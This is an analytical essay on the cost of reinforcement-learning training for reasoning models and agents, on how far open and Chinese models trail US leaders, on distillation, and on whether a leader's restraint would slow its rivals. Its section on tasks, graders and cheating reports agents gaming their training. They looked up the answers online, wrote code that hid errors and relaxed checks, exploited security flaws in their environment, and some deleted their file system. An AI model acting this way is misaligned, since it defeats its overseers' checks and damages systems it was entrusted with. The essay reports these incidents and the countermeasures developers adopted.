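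Zeng and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o look through the models' answers for useful reasoning habits listed by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, including checking intermediate results and backing out of a failed approach. In the Mistral model, checking and backtracking went from almost no answers to about half. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models had these habits before training, and the habits hardly changed although the models' scores rose. Since most early reproductions used Qwen, some of the reported "aha moments" probably came from Alibaba's base models. Counting words such as "wait", as DeepSeek had done, was a poor way to detect the habits, because in one model the words stayed rare while checking became much more common.

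Pass@k has its own weakness when the number of attempts is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 12% of the time. A base model can therefore be credited with problems it cannot otherwise solve, which makes training look less useful than it is.

A controlled experiment from December 2025 avoids this problem and helps settle the dispute. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch so that they would know exactly what the models had seen before reinforcement learning began, which nobody outside Alibaba can know about Qwen. The training data was 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring a known number of arithmetic operations between two and ten. The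 researchers then applied GRPO with problems of various lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of two to ten operations, as Yang Yue's group would expect. But when the researchers trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Training on questions that were too easy or far too hard mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps had been testing different kinds of task. Standard mathematics is well covered in a base model's training text, so reinforcement learning has little to add there.

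In another test they changed the setting of the stories, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. If none or only 0.1% of the base model's training examples used the new setting, reinforcement learning did not enable it to apply its skills there. With 1% it did, even for the longest problems, although the examples in that setting were of the simplest kind.

These are tiny models doing arithmetic, and it is hard to say where the limits of a large model's ability lie. But the pattern fits what happened in larger models. When the Hong Kong group trained a weak 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on hard problems, it produced almost nothing that could be rewarded and its training collapsed, while a Qwen model of the same size did better when trained on hard problems than on easy ones. So reinforcement learning can add ability, but it does so by extending what the base model can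 already sometimes do.

### The need for published base models

The results in *SimpleRL-Zoo* show how much the starting point matters. These are average scores on six mathematics tests for five of the ten models:

| Base model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 11.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | 22.0 |
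| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | 16.0 |

The models made fairly similar gains from different starting scores. Qwen2.5 7B scored almost twice as high before any reinforcement learning as the slightly larger Llama model did after it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' high starting scores to the large amount of AI-written text in their training data. The comparison is not exact, because they had to give the weaker models easier problems, and the gains can overstate how much a model improved. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved mostly on grade-school arithmetic, still solved no AIME problems in its single run, and sometimes filled its longer answers with gibberish in several languages.

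Part of the gain also comes from fixing problems unrelated to reasoning. Base models often fail to stop after answering, or give the answer in a form the scoring program cannot read, and reinforcement learning quickly corrects this. Hu and colleagues found that their models learned the required format early in training, even though they were rewarded only for correct answers. Penalising badly formatted answers can hinder learning. When Zeng and colleagues did so, a Llama model optimised for the format and never learned to solve the problems.

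The premise that many developers can afford the method is therefore true only while someone else pays for the base model. A group with a few thousand dollars could produce a respectable mathematics model in 2025 because Alibaba had spent far more on Qwen and given away the weights. Moonshot trained its own base model, but few organisations could do the same. This supports Mowshowitz's view that releasing weights matters more than publishing a paper about reinforcement learning. If companies stopped releasing strong base models, small groups could still use the ones they had already downloaded, but they could not cheaply build on later, more capable ones.

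## Does a recipe for mathematics let anyone train a capable agent?

The small models of early 2025 learned to answer a mathematics question in a single response. An agent works through a task in dozens of steps and sees the result of each before it chooses the next. DeepSeek's training algorithm works for such tasks with small changes, but a developer also needs thousands of suitable tasks, software in which the model can attempt them, reliable ways to judge the results, and enough computing power to run everything at once.

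In 2025 a developer could match the leaders at mathematics and still be far behind them at agentic tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) compares Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi scored 94.5% on the 2025 AIME, against Claude's 87.0%. On Tool-Decathlon, a test of long tasks that involve several software tools, Kimi scored 17.6% against Claude's 38.6%.

### One software repair, from prompt to reward

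In July 2025 the cloud company Together AI and Agentica, the academic project behind DeepScaleR, released a coding agent, DeepSWE-Preview. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes its training in detail. The team started from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, and trained it on 4,500 real software problems from the R2E-Gym collection.

For each problem, the system starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's code and everything needed to run it. The prompt describes the bug. The model reasons about it and then uses one of four tools to run a command, search the files, view or edit a file, or submit its work. The container returns the output, which the model reads before its next step. In the final tests, the model could take up to 100 steps.

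When the model submits its changes, the system runs a selection of the project's own tests on the code. Some of these tests failed because of the bug and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they all pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

The model makes eight attempts at each problem. As in GRPO, training compares the attempts with one another, but here an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. If two attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. The algorithm applies the advantage only to tokens the model wrote, not to tool output.

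Subbarao Kambhampati's objection to R1, that training also rewards dead ends, is stronger when an attempt takes dozens of steps. A model may fix a bug in ten steps and then edit random files, and if the tests still pass, training rewards those edits too. The team reduced this problem by ignoring attempts that reached the limit on time, steps or text length.

The run took six days on 64 H100 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours, which would cost about $18,000 at $2 an hour. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug repair, rose from 23% to 42%. It reached 59% when the model made 16 attempts at each problem and the team's checking software picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77% in DeepSeek's comparison a few months later. A small team could therefore train a useful agent at this price, but not one of the best.

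### Tasks, graders and cheating

The choice of tasks mattered a great deal. When the DeepSWE team tried two other public collections of software problems, the model often failed every attempt at a problem and improved little. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments, and several said a model should solve a task at least 2% or 3% of the time. Training on such tasks is still expensive. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and makes eight attempts at a task, all eight fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With 64 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 27%, but the developer pays for eight times as many attempts.

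Judging an agent's attempt is also harder than checking a numerical answer. Software tests may pass a bad fix, or reject a good one that differs from the original. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes its precautions in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models it trained as agents. One agent attempts each programming task four times, and another compares its own assessment of the four solutions with the test results. Where a correct fix is available, Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times to find tasks whose results vary by chance.

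Agents also have more ways to cheat than models that only answer questions. When Xiaomi's model had to fix a bug in an old version of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, it downloaded the newest version to read the official fix. Xiaomi then restricted network access and deleted traces of later versions. It had another agent search for leaks, and repeated the clean-up until that agent found none. In the final run, Xiaomi confirmed cheating in fewer than 2% of attempts, though its monitors may have missed some. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports worse trouble at DeepSeek, where agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the software around them, and some deleted the file system they were working in.

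A model can learn bad habits even from solutions that pass the tests without cheating. When Xiaomi rewarded a model only for passing tests, the model increasingly wrote code that hid errors and relaxed checks. Xiaomi therefore added a grading agent that compares the successful solutions and shifts reward towards the better ones.

Running so many long attempts at once is another engineering problem. The DeepSWE experiments started thousands of containers at once and crashed the software that managed them. At Xiaomi, the average running time differed 66-fold between sources of tasks. Waiting for the slowest attempts would have left chips idle, so the company interrupts unfinished attempts when it updates the model and resumes them afterwards. Its runs still broke down because of faulty chip memory, a lost network connection and data that overflowed a computer's memory. DeepSeek wrote its own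 system to run millions of isolated environments at the same time. Competent engineers can solve all these problems, but a hobbyist or a small research group would struggle to.

### What the makers of open models built

DeepSeek dealt with the shortage of tasks by having models build them. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it assembled about 85,000 tasks, including 50,000 web searches, 25,000 software repairs and 4,417 tasks from 1,827 artificial environments. In each environment, an agent collected data on a subject such as travel and wrote tools for looking things up. It then wrote a task, a solution and a program to check answers, and gradually made the task harder.

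In one task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A valid plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The finished model scored 35.2% on Tool-Decathlon, twice Kimi K2 Thinking's score and close to Claude's, although its reinforcement learning had not included that test's tools.

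Nine months later, DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with no new algorithm for this phase. It attributes essentially all of the gains to more numerous, varied and checkable tasks. Agents built many of these from public code and from work sessions that employees and partners had shared. So a lack of tasks and environments held other developers back, rather than a lack of the algorithm in the R1 paper. DeepSeek has described its tasks and environments, but they are much harder to reproduce from a description than the algorithm is.

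Xiaomi shared some of these as well, releasing its training software, the logs of its runs, a selection of its environments and a small 9-billion-parameter model. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero, and the attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens.

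During the run, the model's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming tasks unrelated to the 2025 agent of the same name. Scores also rose by about 16 points in tests where Xiaomi connected the model to tools through programs not used in training, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one setup.

Xiaomi's own tests put the finished model close to the leaders in programming and office work, but well behind in attacking software:

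| Test | Previous MiMo Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 19.0% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Toolathlon-Verified (tasks across several tools) | 49.1% | 76.9% | 80.6% | 74.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (complex command-line tasks) | 1.5% | 34.9% | 49.0% | 39.9% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 16.6% | 47.9% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

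Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models in the last two columns. Other open developers have similar strengths and weaknesses. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed models on standard agent tests but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with 375 billion parameters, beats one version of GPT-5.6 on Toolathlon-Verified, but its main weakness is also expert science. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 32% on ExploitBench. Open models therefore match closed ones on everyday work but not on the abilities that worry governments most, although Xiaomi nearly tripled its ExploitBench score in one generation.

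The four best-documented projects compare as follows:

| Model | Tasks | Scale of training | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview, July 2025 | 4,500 software problems | about 9,200 chip-hours | weights, data, code, logs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | about 85,000, in code, search and general tasks | over 10% of the cost of pretraining | weights, description of method |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | built by agents from real work and public code | millions of environments at once | weights, description of method |
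| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, October 2026 | code, office work, design and security | $2.6 million of reinforcement learning | selected environments, software, logs, a distilled 9B model |

### The rising cost of the best agents

Reinforcement learning used to take a tiny share of the computation used to train a model. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), everything DeepSeek did after building its base model took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the 2.66 million used for pretraining, the text-prediction phase. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share for R1-Zero at 3.75%. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it was over 10%, which would be at least 266,000 chip-hours, or $530,000, if DeepSeek measured it against V3's pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar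 increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, studied what the extra computation buys. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as computation C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, three times C_mid brings 75% of the gain and nine times brings 90%, so the last improvements take the most computation. The ceiling depends on technical choices. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, which a group limited to short runs might never notice.

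The study took more than 400,000 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that would be more than $800,000, and Meta's chips were newer and more expensive. Khatri and colleagues write that experiments on this scale sideline most academics. However, they published the results, including a way to predict a long run from its early part, so others don't need to repeat the work. Their curves may not hold for agents, since the tasks were single questions with checkable answers.

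Environments cost money too. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 for one task. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a convincing copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

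It is less clear whether tasks or computing power cost more. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells environments, calculates that a task uses $480 of computation per training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Since developers reuse tasks about five times, it concludes that each task uses $2,400 of computation, which makes expensive tasks seem worth buying.

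The estimate is probably too high for many developers. Mechanize attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 for R1-Zero, and Xiaomi also used 16. Xiaomi trained on 1,568 tasks in each of at least 30 updates, so its $2.6 million comes to at most $55 per task. At that rate, a bought task would cost several times more than the computation to train on it, so a developer that can generate good tasks automatically has a large advantage.

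The leading laboratories spend far more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though this includes the cost of serving customers.

### The falling price of a given ability

The best agents cost more to train each year, but any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

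These figures measure the price of using a model, not of training one. The two are related because a model in training spends much of its time attempting tasks. In Xiaomi's run, attempts accounted for 44% of the computing cost and grading for another 13%. Epoch did not measure how fast the cost of training an agent of fixed ability falls, but if it also fell 13-fold a year, Xiaomi's $2.6 million would become $200,000 after one year and about $15,000 after two. Salaries will not fall that fast, but published environments and models that build tasks reduce the work staff have to do.

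A developer willing to be a year or two late can therefore save a lot of money. The saving does not help it catch up with a leader, which benefits from the same falling prices and spends more each year.

### Who can train which agents

| Developer | What it can train in late 2026 | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | a small agent for a narrow task, starting from a downloaded model | up to a few thousand dollars |
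| University group | a medium-sized agent for one field, such as bug repair | tens of thousands of dollars |
| Funded start-up | a strong agent for programming or office work, starting from downloaded weights | millions of dollars |
| Large laboratory | a general agent at or near the frontier, including its base model | hundreds of millions of dollars or more |

These cost estimates are rough. DeepSWE's $18,000 is the best guide for a university group, although Together AI helped with the engineering and managed the chips. A hobbyist can start with Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model and environments, but gets much more from running an agent someone else has trained. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, though the tests mostly measured knowledge and conversation.

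The estimate for start-ups is inferred from Xiaomi's spending. Its $2.6 million excludes the cost of training the base model on 30 trillion tokens and then training it further on examples of agents at work. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 58.4% on long programming tasks before its reinforcement learning began. A start-up could avoid most of that expense by downloading a model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is already a capable agent, but it would still need good tasks and a team that can keep a large training run going. The founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier often prefer to train on examples of successful work because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

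The premise that developers who follow the recipe get capable agents is false for hobbyists, partly true for universities, and true for companies with a few million dollars, good engineers and someone else's base model. The futility argument depends on there being enough independent companies that the loss of one makes little difference, so it doesn't matter that hobbyists fail. By autumn 2026, at least DeepSeek and Xiaomi could train agents that came close to the best American ones at ordinary software work.

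## How far behind are followers, and do they depend on the leaders?

The futility argument holds only if other developers would soon match a leader's abilities and could do so without the leader. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight and Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. It is harder to establish how much of that speed their developers owe to the American companies.

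### From o1 to R1

Even for R1, the lag depends on which version of OpenAI's o1 one measures from. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. But R1's mathematics scores matched those of the full o1, which OpenAI had released on 17 December, five weeks before R1.

DeepSeek took longer to catch up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the full o1 scored 142.7, and DeepSeek's updated R1, released more than five months later in May 2025, scored 142.2. DeepSeek had caught up in contest mathematics, its main training subject, well before then.

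### How researchers measure a lag

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

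The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

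The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, and the leaders had been gaining about 14 points a year, so the gap represents about seven months of progress. Six or seven months is a better estimate than four for how long followers take to fully match a leader.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, borrows a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

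p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new open-weight model, V4 Pro, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from test results, then compares models by ability and release date. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

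News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Epoch's 8-point gap was only about 5% of the leaders' scores, but it represented more than half a year of progress. The percentage also depends on where the designers of a scale put its zero.

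### Why tests disagree

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI had fixed its own list of tests before it saw any results, and the list included two that were not public. Some of its results were:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
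| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

All three models score near the maximum in mathematics, where a test can no longer show which is ahead. Developers can also tune a model for a public test, or train on its questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Faulty hosting of open models may account for some of the difference. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on rented servers and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science test.

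Private questions explain only part of the gap, since V4 Pro scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges that anyone can download. The gap also seems to grow with the length of a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than narrow tasks.

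Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, also did much better on the 35 tests its maker published than on hacking. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But when the two government institutes jointly tested its hacking ability, they found it significantly below the most recent leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

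METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success. By this measure, METR found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models similar to the leading models of late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year or more. This estimate is old, and louismegatron, a forum user, found no results for Chinese models on METR's newer set of tasks.

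Using METR's older data, louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match the leaders by trying each task twice, and would still be cheaper. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. Retrying helps only if the user can tell which attempt worked and the model does not fail for the same reason every time. When it does help, the lag in months overstates the follower's practical disadvantage.

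The main estimates are:

| Source and date | Models compared with the leaders | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | DeepSeek, mid-2025 | length of software tasks | roughly half a year or more |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | best Chinese models | general | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models | general | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
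| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's July figures come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The estimates do not show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly.

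A follower can also become dangerous before it catches up with the leaders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### The gap among the leading companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro within two weeks. All three scored between 155 and 157 on the index, according to Epoch AI.

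In November 2026, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted only days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gap is about four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

OpenAI could not have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days, since training a model takes months. The two companies must have been developing similar abilities in parallel. If either had stopped in the summer, the other would probably have reached the same level at about the same time. So the premise that others will train such agents about as soon is very strong when only one leading company holds back. If all the leading American companies held back, the nearest followers would be several months behind, and they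 would also lose whatever help they had been getting from the leaders.

### Seeing that something is possible

A leader helps its rivals just by succeeding. Once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put serious effort into repeating it, an effect that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares to the four-minute mile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

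The same thing happened after o1, when several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, some with much less computation. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

A leader cannot take this kind of help back. If every leading laboratory stopped training agents tomorrow, everyone would still know that agents trained in this way can do useful work. By holding back, a leader can only avoid demonstrating things that others do not yet know are possible or worth the cost.

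Followers also have much of the work left to do after they learn that a method works. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use far more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If they could simply copy the leaders' discoveries, they would need fewer experiments. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

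### Published methods and weights

Followers depend less on what the American leaders publish. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had released an open-weight Qwen model that scored 145.8, so Chinese developers already had a stronger domestic model to build on.

Followers also invent methods of their own, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, and this work would continue if the American companies stopped. In a standard language model, each layer of the network adds its output to a running total with equal weight, which dilutes the contribution of any one layer. Moonshot developed a way for each layer to choose which earlier outputs to draw on. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that, in Moonshot's experiments, this gave the same performance with 20% less training computation.

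Followers have not overtaken the leaders. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States. Many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which can run more experiments. The leaders can also adopt anything the followers publish, so published methods help both groups and do little to close the gap.

### Distillation

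The most disputed form of dependence is distillation from a leader's models. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch quotes, thinks this much data from Claude could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training.

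By July 2026 American AI companies wanted Washington to regulate distillation by Chinese developers, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). The American companies have a commercial interest in this because the Chinese developers sell cheaper models. That is a reason to want outside evidence, but only the companies can see how customers use their services.

DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. The reproductions of early 2025 support this denial but cannot prove it, because most of them started from Qwen models, whose training data contained AI-written text that outsiders cannot trace. The denial also does not cover DeepSeek's later models, which Anthropic's accusation could concern.

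It is easier to estimate how much distillation helps than to establish who has done it. Epoch's evidence is patchy, but it suggests that distillation can reduce the computation a developer needs several-fold. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its method. Followers' disadvantage in computation is larger than this saving. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch concludes that distillation narrows the gap but probably does not close it.

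Distillation into a small model also transfers some abilities better than others. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 83.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, not far below R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8%, less than half of R1's 71.5%. Larger distilled models lost less, with the 32-billion-parameter version scoring 62.1%. The leading open models of 2026 didn't have this weakness. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored 90% and 91% on the same science questions, about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

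Copying is even less sufficient for agents. Lambert points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, with its own trial and error, to reason well in many kinds of environment. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had to build their own tasks and systems for this, though a leader's outputs can give a model a better start. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, similarly argues that Chinese laboratories have their own strong researchers and base models, and that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch to the frontier.

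Suppose distillation cuts the computation a follower needs to a third. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch estimates for using models, a follower without distillation would have to wait about five months for the same saving. By this rough calculation, losing access to the leaders' outputs could almost double a six-month lag. Training costs may fall more slowly, which would make the wait longer.

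### Whose restraint would slow the followers

If Anthropic alone stopped training new agents, followers would hardly slow down, because they could learn from OpenAI's models instead and OpenAI would keep showing what was possible. If all the leading companies stopped, followers could still distil the existing models and use every published method, so they would probably continue at nearly the same pace until they approached the level at which the leaders had stopped. After that they would have to make their own discoveries and run their own failed experiments, with less computation than the leaders had.

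A leader can also continue training powerful models but keep them private or offer them only to selected customers, which leaves followers with weaker models to learn from. Epoch AI notes that leading companies already withhold some of their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. They lose sales by doing so, and rivals may still learn from the news that such a model exists.

The best test of dependence would be to cut followers off from the leaders' outputs and see whether their lag grew. Something like this began in 2026, with a crackdown on distillation. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the crackdown. But American export controls had also left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, so a longer lag would not show whether the crackdown or the chip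 shortage had slowed them. Sequoia expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

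## If others will train agents anyway, does holding back achieve anything?

Even if other developers will train capable agents, the leader's restraint could make a difference, because those developers might train them later, use them less widely or handle them less safely.

People have sometimes taken years to pursue technologies that look inevitable in hindsight. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody tried seriously to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts uses this example in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) to argue that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that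 a possible technology could provide. Even if Bostrom is right, his conjecture does not specify how soon this would happen.

### How long the first agents would be delayed

If the leader stops, the first agents of a given ability arrive when the next developer gets there. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the rivals' lags in months, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the extra time each rival needs when it can no longer learn from the leader. The delay is

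D = min(L₁ + c₁, L₂ + c₂, …)

A leader that only pauses causes a delay as long as the pause or as long as D, whichever is shorter. Three cases show how much depends on the nearest rival:

| Nearest rival's lag | Extra time without the leader's help | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 1 month |
| 8 months | none | 8 months |
| 8 months | 5 months | 13 months |

The first case resembles a single American laboratory stopping while its competitors continue, and recent leads have sometimes lasted only days. The other two resemble all the leading American companies stopping, with Chinese developers next behind them. The five extra months are the earlier rough estimate of the delay for a follower that loses access to the leaders' outputs.

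The table omits the many small groups that R1 equipped. Suppose a thousand universities and start-ups are at least 18 months behind. Removing them all or adding another thousand would not change the delay, because only rivals close enough to come first affect it. If one rival's lag is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 months, the expected delay is 8 months. With two such rivals working independently, the earlier one arrives after 6.7 months on average, and with four the average is 5.6 months. R1 therefore weakened the case for restraint mainly by strengthening DeepSeek and a few others near the front.

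Small groups matter more if the danger comes from large numbers of people having agents. The key date is then when thousands of groups can afford to train or run them. A leader's restraint delays that date only to the extent that those groups rely on its models or discoveries.

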